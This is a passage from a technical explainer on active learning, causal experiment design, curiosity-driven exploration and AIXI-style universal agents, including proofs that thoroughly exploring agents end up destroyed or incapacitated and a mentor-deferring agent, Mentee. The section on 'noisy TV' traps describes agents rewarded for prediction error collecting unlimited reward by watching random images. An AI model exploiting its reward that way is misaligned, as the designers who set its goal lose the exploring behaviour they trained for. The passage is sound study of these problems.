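If we label random items, we know only that the threshold lies between the highest negative and the lowest positive so far. After 100 labels, this gap is about 0.02 wide, so the next random item has about a 98% chance of falling outside it, where we already know the label. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so we need on the order of 1,000 labels.

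A learner using binary search requests the label at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the gap, so ten answers reduce it to 1/1024. No other sequence of yes-or-no questions can do much better, because telling 1,000 possible positions apart takes about 10 bits and each answer supplies at most one. According to Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*, reaching an error rate of ε generally takes about 1/ε random labels or log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. Binary search therefore needs about 20 labels when random labelling needs a million.

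### Where choosing saves little

This saving depends on the problem. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, replaces the threshold with a short interval on the line, where points inside are positive and points outside are negative. If the interval is 0.001 wide and could be in any of 1,000 places, a query almost always returns a negative label and eliminates one place, so its expected information gain is only 0.011 bits. The learner must query about 500 places to have an even chance of finding the interval, so it gains little over labelling points at random.

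A long interval is much easier to learn. If it covers a fifth of the line, the learner will find a positive item after requesting labels for about five random items, and can then find the two ends with two binary searches of about ten labels each.

Dasgupta measures the difference with a number ρ, the splitting index. It is defined over all pairs of hypotheses that disagree on more than a share ε of the items. Whichever label comes back, a good query eliminates at least one hypothesis from at least a fraction ρ of these pairs. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels in the worst case. For thresholds ρ is 1/2, but for short intervals it is only about ε, so the learner needs about as many labels as it would with random labelling.

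Noise also limits the saving. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, ten labels are all correct only 35% of the time, and one early error permanently sends a binary search into the wrong half of the line. Asking for each label several times and taking a majority vote helps if the errors are independent, but not if the same item always gets the same wrong label.

Suppose the best rule in the class still errs on a share ν of the items, and the learner wants to come within ε of that error rate. For small ε, random labelling needs a number of labels proportional to ν/ε². Dasgupta cites a proof that an active learner can't in general do better than ν²/ε². With ν = 0.05, choosing the data can't in general reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of about 20, ignoring constants, whereas the saving for the noiseless threshold was exponential.

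For two decades researchers could guarantee even this much only for some classes of hypotheses, because their bounds contained extra factors that might cancel the gain. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed those factors and proved that every class benefits.

The gain may also appear only late in learning. In a simulation with ten-dimensional data and a best possible error of 5%, Dasgupta found no advantage until the learner's error had fallen to about 8%. After 50 chosen labels, it matched what random labelling achieved with about 500. This was a best case, since the learner used a bound that nobody could calculate without already knowing the best rule.

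### The bias in chosen data

The data a learner chooses do not resemble the population they came from. In an example from Dasgupta, scaled here to 1,000 items, the items lie along a line. From left to right, there are 450 negatives, 50 positives, 25 negatives, 25 positives and another 450 positives. The best threshold lies just to the left of the 50 positives and misclassifies only the 25 negatives to its right.

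A common method labels a few random items, fits a threshold, and then keeps asking about the item nearest to it. The random items probably all come from the two big groups, so the first threshold falls somewhere in the small mixed group between them, and all later questions are about that group too. The learner settles between that group's 25 negatives and 25 positives. It gets 50 items wrong, even with unlimited labels, because it never asks about the 50 positives further left. The player who never tries the better slot machine has the same problem, since neither collects the data that would correct the mistake.

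One remedy is for the learner to keep every threshold that still fits the labels and ask for the label of any item on which those thresholds disagree. The neglected group lies in the region of disagreement, so the learner eventually asks about its items. With noisy labels, the learner keeps every threshold whose error is close to the lowest so far. This strategy is cautious because it requests any label that is at all informative, not just the most informative one.

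Another remedy is importance weighting, which Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, build into the choice of labels. The learner picks items at random with unequal but known probabilities, and an item that was unlikely to be picked counts for more. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that simple inverse weights are wrong when each item can be picked only once. If the pool has N items, the learner will label M of them, and it picked the m-th with probability q, the right weight is

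v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1 ).

When a learner labels 10 of 100 items and picks them uniformly at random, every label gets a weight of 1. If the first item was five times as likely to be picked as it would be under uniform picking, its weight is 0.27. If it was a fifth as likely, its weight is 4.64. No weight can make up for an item that had no chance of being picked, so a learner that always takes the top-ranked item has to add some randomness.

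Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights that remove the bias of active learning helped in linear regression, where every data point shifts the whole fitted line. In neural networks, the weights often made no difference or made results worse, apparently because the bias partly offsets overfitting.

Chosen data are especially risky when all of the learner's hypotheses are false. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning uses its model both to choose the data and to interpret them. Say a learner assumes that y is a straight-line function of x between −1 and 1, but in fact y = x². Measurements at the two ends would best determine a straight line, so a learner that maximises information gain takes every measurement there. Both ends give y = 1, and the learner concludes that y is 1 everywhere. Its mean squared error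 is 0.53, six times that of a line fitted to evenly spread measurements. Because the learner never measures points in between, it can't discover the curve, and weighting its data doesn't help.

Tang and colleagues split such an error into three parts: the error of the best available hypothesis (0.09 here), the distance between that hypothesis and the one the learner arrived at (0.44), and a term for whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other (zero here). Their selection rule rewards representative data and data whose errors offset the model's, in addition to information gain, and it outperformed information gain alone in their experiments. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead changes how the learner updates its beliefs, replacing the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that is often less sensitive to a wrong model.

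### Two causal stories for one survey

Asking for a label doesn't change it, but an experimenter sometimes has to change something and observe the result to answer a question, as in the barometer example.

Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 40 sleep badly and are stressed, 40 sleep well and are calm, and the other 20 are split evenly between the two mixed cases. Bad sleep might cause stress, or stress might cause bad sleep. Any joint distribution can be written in both orders:

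P(sleep) · P(stress | sleep) = P(stress) · P(sleep | stress).

Both theories therefore fit the survey equally well. If nothing favours one direction of the arrow in advance, even a survey of a million people would have an expected information gain of zero about that direction.

Now researchers toss a coin for each volunteer and keep half of them awake at night. If bad sleep causes stress, about 80% of this group will be stressed. If stress causes bad sleep, the coin has cut the only link, and the figure stays at 50%. After about twenty sleepless volunteers, the odds in favour of the true theory will typically be around 50 to 1 or better. (This assumes that no third factor, such as a noisy street, affects both.)

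With three or more variables, observation can sometimes show which way a causal link runs. Two independent causes of the same effect become dependent once we know the effect. For example, if a lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. But if every pair of variables in the graph is directly linked, this pattern doesn't appear, and observation alone can't determine the direction of any link.

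### How many experiments identify a causal graph?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments a researcher needs to find every causal arrow among N variables. In each experiment, the researcher randomises some or none of the variables and observes all N. They assumed no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection bias, and that each experiment shows exactly which variables are independent of which.

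For any pair of variables, an experiment can do one of three things:

- If it randomises one of the pair, it shows whether that variable directly affects the other. If there is no effect, an arrow might still run the other way.
- If it randomises neither, it shows whether the two have a direct link, but not necessarily the direction.
- If it randomises both, it reveals nothing about the link between them.

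Each pair among N variables needs either a test for a link and a test of direction, or a test in each direction. If researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, this takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If they can randomise any number together, it takes ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down.

The logarithm comes from numbering the variables in binary. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered from 000 to 111. Experiment 1 randomises the variables with a 1 in the first place, experiment 2 those with a 1 in the second, and experiment 3 those with a 1 in the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable but not the other, which tests the direction of any link between them. Variable 111 is randomised in all three experiments, so its links have to be checked in a fourth, which randomises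 nothing and only observes.

| Variables | One randomised at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Intermediate cases fall in between. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised at once, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 19.

Suppose that in a greenhouse, light raises the temperature, and both light and temperature affect plant growth. Eberhardt and colleagues work through a graph of this kind. Three variables allow 25 graphs, and observation alone would narrow these to six, one for each order in which the variables could influence one another.

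First we randomise the temperature with a heater and a cooler. Temperature and growth still vary together, so temperature affects growth. Light and temperature are now independent, but become dependent once we know the growth, so growth must be an effect of both. We still can't tell whether light affects temperature, because the heater and cooler have overridden any such influence, so two graphs remain. Next we randomise the light with lamps and shades. The temperature responds, so light affects temperature, and only one graph is left.

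The order of experiments affects how fast the possibilities shrink. If we had started by randomising growth, say by trimming the plants, we would have learned only that growth affects neither of the others and that light and temperature are directly linked, which leaves eight graphs. Starting from 25 equally likely graphs, this experiment yields 1.6 bits of information, while randomising the temperature yields 3.6. We can't know these figures beforehand, but we can calculate their expected values. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces this approach to work by Tong and Koller and by Murphy in 2001, and reports a later result that even imperfect advice about the graph can greatly reduce the number of interventions needed.

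The bounds apply to the number of experiments, not the number of measurements in each, and in practice the measurements may require more resources. Hidden common causes are a bigger problem, because an observed link between two variables then no longer shows that one causes the other. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N experiments on single variables, or 2 · log₂ N on groups, would still be enough to find the causal relations among the observed variables.

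*Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) relaxes these assumptions by allowing feedback loops in linear systems. Observation narrows the possibilities to a list of graphs, and each intervention on a variable reveals which equation governs it. The learner picks the interventions it expects to rule out the most graphs.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyzes the average case, rather than the worst case, when researchers intervene on randomly chosen single variables. The analysis allows hidden confounders, provided that every intervention detectably shifts every variable downstream of it. In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows whose direction remains wrong falls in proportion to 1/N. In sparse graphs, where each variable has only a few links, that share does not necessarily approach zero as N grows,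 but it varies less from graph to graph.

A learner can also discover for itself where to intervene. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trained a policy to choose interventions for estimating how strongly variables affect one another. The policy made 99.8% of its interventions on direct causes of variables that have several direct causes.

### Bits that don't help

Information gain counts all bits equally. Suppose the villagers drink only from well 1 and use the other three for irrigation. A perfect test of a mixture from wells 3 and 4 gains 1 bit, compared with 0.81 for testing well 1, but it gives only 0.31 bits about the well they drink from. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in machine learning, where a learner may use its labels to learn about parameters that hardly affect the predictions anyone needs.

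Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, value an experiment by the decision that follows it. The learner picks the experiment with the lowest expected future loss:

EFL(x) = Σ P(y | x) · (lowest expected loss of any action, given y).

Suppose closing well 1 needlessly carries a loss of 1, and drinking from it when it is contaminated carries a loss of 10. With no test, the villagers should close it, and their expected loss is 0.75. Testing well 1 reduces the expected loss to 0. Testing the mixture from wells 3 and 4 reduces it only to 0.25, because a negative result leaves a 50% chance that well 1 is contaminated, so the villagers still close it. Rossa and colleagues prove that maximising information gain is a special case of choosing the test that minimises expected loss. In this case, the final action is to state a probability for each hypothesis, and the loss is the negative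 logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one.

Information gain also doesn't measure an experiment's effects, such as harm to participants. Binary search is the fastest way to find the highest safe dose of a drug, but it would give the first volunteer a dose with an even chance of being harmful. Real trials start low and raise the dose in small steps, which yields less information per volunteer. An agent can be similarly cautious if its loss includes the harm it does, but then it is no longer maximising information.

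### Attraction to noise

An agent in a complicated environment usually can't calculate its information gain, so designers have given it simpler goals, such as seeking out whatever it predicts badly. This goal rewards the first term of the information gain, H(y | x) − Σ P(θ) · H(y | θ, x), and omits the second. If the environment is deterministic, the second term is zero, so omitting it changes nothing. But for a fair coin, the first term is one bit at every toss, even if the agent already knows the coin is fair and learns nothing from tossing it.

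*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a small grid world in which a tile next to the starting position emits random percepts. Two agents that sought entropy (unpredictable percepts) stopped exploring and kept watching the tile. An agent that maximised information gain ignored the tile and explored normally, because watching it did not change the agent's beliefs. Neither kind of agent seeks reward, whereas reward-seeking universal agents, such as AIXI, explore only as far as they expect exploration to increase their reward.

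The same trap works on neural networks. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television into a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Agents driven by prediction error then learned to reach the goal much more slowly, though some eventually reached it consistently. *CIG* (2026) builds similar traps, in which the agent can call up a new random image at any time, and notes that an agent rewarded for prediction error could collect unlimited reward this way without exploring.

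Active learners that always request a label for the item they are least sure about can also end up with labels that are nearly random. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) avoids this by letting the learner decline to classify such items.

Learning progress is a substitute for information gain that takes less computation. It rewards a fall in prediction error, not the error itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) both use it, and *Curiosity-Critic* tests it on a 30-by-30 grid where the agent can learn to predict one half and the other half is pure noise. Random images yield no lasting progress, so the agent eventually stops getting rewarded for watching them. It still has to watch them for a while, because at first it can't tell noise from a pattern it hasn't learned yet.

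## How does AIXI turn Solomonoff induction into action, and does it explore enough?

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, combines Solomonoff induction with exhaustive planning. No agent can achieve higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but AIXI may have no reason to collect the evidence that would correct the prior.

### From predicting percepts to choosing actions

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which we can think of as programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce percepts. For every sequence of actions, an environment ν assigns a probability to every sequence of percepts, which we write as ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). The double bar separates the percepts, which ν predicts, from the actions, which ν only receives. AIXI averages over all computable environments:

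ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

As in Solomonoff induction, the starting weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), which favours simple environments, and Bayes' rule updates the weights, here on percepts alone:

w(ν | history) ∝ w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

Next, AIXI needs a plan. Suppose it will live for m steps and is now at step t. It works backwards from the end. For every history that could exist by step m, it calculates the average reward of each possible last action, using the mixture's probabilities for the percepts, and keeps the best action. Now it knows what each of those histories is worth, so it can do the same for step m − 1, and so on back to the present. In one line, AIXI takes the action aₜ that achieves the first maximum in

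max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | history ‖ aₜ…aₘ),

where each "max" ranges over one action, each Σ ranges over the percept that follows it, and the r's are the rewards.

Information is valuable to AIXI because the maxima and sums alternate. AIXI chooses aₜ₊₁ after receiving the percept eₜ, so it can plan to try something and continue only if it works. If it had to fix all its actions in advance, every maximum would come before every sum, and nothing it learned could change what it did.

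No program can compute ξ, so none can compute AIXI. Planning would take a lot of computation even if the environment were known. With two actions and two percepts, each step has four branches, so 20 steps have about a trillion possible sequences. Hutter describes a version that could run in principle. At every step, it gives each program of up to l bits a time limit t and follows the best proposal it can verify. Its running time grows in proportion to t · 2^l, so ten more bits make it about a thousand times slower.

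### Why AIXI needs no do-operator

In the game with the prize and the frog, AIXI would have two main hypotheses, "box 1 holds the prize" and "box 2 holds the prize". Each specifies what the player will find in whichever box they open. If AIXI opens box 1, both hypotheses keep their weight of 1/2, because the update has no factor for the action like the P(a | θ) that misled the imitator. AIXI then correctly predicts a prize with probability 1/2.

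When AIXI chooses an action, it selects which row of a probability table applies, but the choice isn't evidence about what the table contains. The do-operator would have nothing to remove, because ν(e | a) is already the probability of percept e if the agent outputs a, whatever its reasons. Other people's actions reach AIXI as percepts, so it does condition on them as evidence. If AIXI watched an informed expert reach for box 1, it would rightly conclude that the prize was there.

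This depends on a clean boundary between agent and world. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it fits a program that plays chess but not an agent whose own computer is part of its environment. If heat slows a robot's processor and changes its choices, those choices carry information about the temperature that AIXI cannot use. Mixtures that also predict actions can use it, but they bring back the risk of self-delusion.

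### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 in world A and 0 in world B. The agent assigns each world a probability of 1/2.

With one step left, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent plays safe. With two steps left, it calculates as follows:

- Risky first: in world A, it earns 1 and then 1 again. In world B, it earns 0, switches, and earns 0.6. The average is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.3.
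- Safe first: it earns 0.6 and learns nothing, so it plays safe again, for a total of 1.2.

The agent therefore tries the risky action, which it would reject if it had only one step. It does so only because it can use the result in later steps, and it receives no bonus for curiosity.

Let p be the probability of world A. Trying the risky action first is worth 2p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 + 1.4p, which exceeds 1.2 only if p is above 3/7. At p = 0.4 it is worth 1.16, so the agent takes the safe action. The reward of 0.6 is the same in both worlds, so p stays at 0.4, and the agent takes the safe action again. If it was in world A, it has earned 1.2 when it could have earned 2, and it will never find this out, even though it predicted all its own rewards exactly right.

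Exploring is worthwhile at lower probabilities when more time remains. A test loses 0.6 if the world is B and gains 0.4 for each of the m remaining steps if the world is A, so it is worthwhile if p is above 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4m).

| Steps left | Exploring pays if the probability of world A is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.015 |

An immortal agent has the same problem if it discounts the future. When each step counts 10% less than the one before, the threshold is the same as for ten steps and never changes. An agent that starts with p = 0.1 will always play safe.

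An agent that explores at first may still stop too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never starting to give reward, and spreads the rest over all values of i, with most of it on early ones. Each step again counts 10% less than the last. Trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if a try fails at step 100, the probability that action 1 will never give reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries action 1 again, even if it would have started giving reward at step 101.

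The agent is right to stop exploring, given its prior, so we can call this a failure only by a standard that doesn't depend on that prior.

### When a Bayes-optimal agent is sure to learn

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per step approaches that of the best policy for that environment. It has to learn which environment it is in, whereas the best policy is chosen with the environment already known.

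Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising. The theorem otherwise assumes only that the class contains the true environment and that the mixture gives every environment in the class positive weight.

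The proof is short. Define a policy's loss in an environment as the total reward by which it falls short of the best policy there. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average loss, weighted by the prior. No loss is negative, so for the true environment μ and any other policy p,

w(μ) · loss of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ ≤ Σ w(ν) · loss of p in ν.

If p is self-optimising, the right side becomes negligible per step as the lifetime grows, so the left side must too.

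In the example with worlds A and B, a good choice for p is the policy that tries the risky action once and then takes whichever action is better. It loses nothing in world A and 0.6 in world B. If the prior on A is 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent's loss in A can be at most 0.99 · 0.6 / 0.01 = 59.4, whatever its lifetime. If it never explored, it would lose 0.4 per step in A, so an agent with a lifetime of 149 steps or more has to explore.

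The long lifetime is essential. For discounting agents, the theorem requires a policy that does nearly as well as possible from any sufficiently late point, even if another policy produced the history up to then. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore calls self-optimisation an off-policy property. With a constant discount of 10% per step, no policy has this property even for worlds A and B. After another policy has taken a thousand safe steps, a policy must either make a test that sacrifices a fixed share of the remaining discounted reward, or delay the test and forgo reward in world A.

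Hutter shows that the theorem covers ergodic Markov decision processes if the agent's horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. "Ergodic" here means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. The theorem does not cover the class of all computable environments, for which AIXI was designed. Suppose in one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in another the doors are swapped. No policy can do well in both, so no policy is self-optimising for any class that includes them.

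### Priors that freeze behaviour

In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal computer matters little in the long run, because switching to a different one adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

For any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever, we can define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call a prior dogmatic if it gives such an environment a very large weight. If this environment has ten times the weight of ξ, the odds stay at ten to one for as long as the agent pulls the left lever, because both give the same probability to every percept. Pulling any other lever then carries a 10/11 chance of never getting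 any reward again, so its expected reward is at most 1/11 of the maximum. An agent that expects more than that from the left lever will never pull another one.

The dogmatic prior is a valid universal prior because it gives every computable environment some weight, but it can make AIXI worse than a coin toss at predicting bits. If the protected policy gets only every third bit right, it earns 1/3 per step, and AIXI keeps following it although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't affected, because it ignores any loss of later rewards.

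We can't rule out such priors just by rejecting universal computers on which ordinary programs become much longer, because giving the punishing environment ten times as much weight lengthens those programs by only four bits. Leike and Hutter describe the computers in their proofs as unnatural, and we shouldn't conclude that a typical AIXI is this stubborn. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer, so we can't prove that a given one is safe.

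Leike and Hutter also show that an older argument for AIXI gives no reason to prefer it to any other policy. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, however, every policy is Pareto-optimal, even one that never does anything. If a rival ever acts differently from a given policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action at that point and 0 forever after the rival's.

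### Why a deterministic agent always misses something

An agent can't undo its choice of door, so perhaps we should ask only that it learn to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is called asymptotic optimality, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of it. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. Under weak asymptotic optimality, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

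Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discounting rule, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. Every long stretch of down lowers the agent's value by a fixed amount, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing such stretches. If each step counts 10% less than the last, three steps are long enough, so after some step T the agent never plays down three times in a row.

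A second environment is identical up to step T, but after that the third consecutive "down" gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The agent sees the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never finds the higher reward. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while the best policy gets more than 3/4. The second environment is computable because it only needs to contain the number T.

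AIXI always takes an action with the highest value, so we can treat it as deterministic and the theorem applies. AIXI doesn't meet the weak standard either. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Computable deterministic agents all fail the weak standard too, because an environment can run a copy of the agent's program and reward only the action that the agent won't take.

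A deterministic agent either stops exploring after some fixed step or keeps having periods in which its value is low. An agent can avoid both problems by exploring at random, with probability 1/t at step t. It explores about 14 times on average in its first million steps and never stops completely, but at any late step it is almost certain to take the action it considers best.

### Agents that explore more than AIXI

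Several agents keep AIXI's mixture of environments but explore more. The simplest change is to replace the reward with expected information gain, which gives a knowledge-seeking agent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) points out that such agents differ from AIXI-style agents only in their utility functions. If the agent assigns probability 0.1 to world A, trying the risky action yields an expected 0.47 bits of information, so a knowledge-seeking agent tries it at once. After that it has nothing left to learn, and all actions have equal value to it.

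*AIXIjs* cites a proof that an agent seeking information gain is asymptotically optimal for that goal in general environments. Noise can distract agents that seek surprising percepts, and for them the guarantee holds only in deterministic environments. Neither result guarantees that the agent will earn any reward.

Optimism is a remedy for agents that do want reward. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that its evidence still allows. In our example, it would assume world A and try the risky action. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal for any finite class of environments, and for compact classes, which are infinite but suitably limited. They add that Bayes-optimal agents can fail even for a finite class of deterministic environments, as our two-world example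 shows.

For larger classes of environments, agents can alternate between maximising reward and exploring. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally maximises expected reward. When the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, it switches to pure knowledge-seeking for one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover nearly all the weight it currently places on future reward. The threshold falls towards zero, so any expected information gain that persists eventually exceeds it. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, and exploration becomes rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its effective horizon grows more slowly than the time it has been running.

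Thompson sampling, the procedure behind the Bayesian control rule, needs no threshold. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. If world A has probability 0.1, this agent will need ten draws on average to select it, and will then try the risky action and learn which world it is in. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs and a 10% discount would never try that action.

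Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best value shrinks to zero. The proof works for any countable class that contains the true environment, and it doesn't need the finite list of environments, the boundedness condition or the consistency condition of Ortega and Braun's earlier theorem. But it gives no rate of convergence, and the agent isn't strongly optimal. For example, if there is always some chance that a detour has just started to lead to a jackpot, the agent will take the detour infinitely often, and because it commits to a whole horizon, it will carry on when it should turn back. Leike and colleagues left open whether the agent is also weakly optimal, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that it is.

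Thompson sampling's guarantee is about the distant future, and the exploration it requires can lose a lot of reward in the near future. Suppose arm 1 of a slot machine pays 0.99, one of 1,000 other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with arm 1 and earns 10 less than an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less than the agent that knows it.

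Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieve the strong version with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At every step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. It also considers expeditions that it could have started a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

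min( 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain ),

where η is a constant, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one and makes long expeditions rare. Inq doesn't commit itself to an expedition, so it has to choose to continue at every step. For a particular three-step expedition, the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000.

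This inefficiency is deliberate, because if Inq had to finish every long expedition it began, its value would keep collapsing, as happens with Thompson sampling. The probability of exploring falls to zero because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. But each informative expedition always had some chance of happening, so it counts as part of Inq's own policy, and the guarantee of accurate on-policy predictions covers it. Inq therefore learns to predict the consequences of every course of action within its horizon and can pick the best. The proof requires that this horizon doesn't keep growing over time, which a constant discount rate ensures.

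Exploring at random with probability 1/t at step t would be simpler, but it isn't enough in general environments. Cohen and colleagues (2020) note that an agent exploring this way can miss something visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to only about 1, so it may well explore at none of them.

### What thorough exploration leads to

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. If the agent has walked into a trap it can't escape, even the best policy from there earns nothing, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this in their original paper, and Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain a large reward.

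We can exclude traps by assumption. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much future reward as if it had followed that policy from the start. In such environments, and with a suitable discounting rule, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses by not knowing the environment shrinks to zero. Much of reinforcement learning relies on the similar assumption that environments are ergodic. This is reasonable for a video game that restarts after every defeat, but not for a helicopter, which a crash can destroy.

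Without that assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either "destroyed" or "incapacitated". More exactly, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this loss as incapacitation because an agent with normal powers in the real world could always do itself serious harm.

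The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent keeps coming to the edge of a cliff but has decided never to jump again after jumping n times. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which jump number n + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must do well in this one too, so it must jump again. The same reasoning applies to every n, so the agent jumps infinitely often. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, it survives 100 jumps with probability 0.37 and 1,000 jumps with probability 0.00004.

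The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring. For Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the conclusion holds even without this assumption. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, so opportunities for it may still arise, but ever more rarely.

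The theorem concerns the limit, so it can't be used to predict how soon a real agent will meet disaster. It also assumes an agent that rules out nothing, not even a world in which the thousandth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, so he could never be sure that he wasn't missing out. A person who refuses to jump has something like a dogmatic prior about cliffs, and is better off with it. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to give up on exploring. But AIXI's safety depends on its prior, and a different prior could make it jump on the first day.

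They propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets the mentor, perhaps a human pilot or surgeon, choose the next actions. Mentee's value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

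Letting the mentor act has an advantage over letting the mentor veto dangerous actions. People may never carry out some complicated and disastrous sequence of actions because it wouldn't occur to them, but if an agent began it, they might fail to veto it because they didn't recognise the danger.

Mentee also avoids self-delusion. It updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy only when the mentor acts, and its beliefs about the environment only when a percept arrives. But this means it can't treat the mentor's choices as evidence about the environment. If the mentor always walks around a patch of ice, Mentee learns that the mentor does this, but not that the ice is thin.

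## Can training across many tasks produce an agent that learns by acting?

AIXI and similar agents update their beliefs and plan ahead at every step, which takes more computation than any real machine can supply. Meta-learning moves most of this computation into training. We train a neural network on a large number of tasks, then give it a new one and leave its weights fixed. The network can still adapt because it has a memory, which may be an internal state that changes with each symbol or, in a transformer, the history itself. The strategy it learns depends on how we score it during training.

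### How training replaces Bayes' rule

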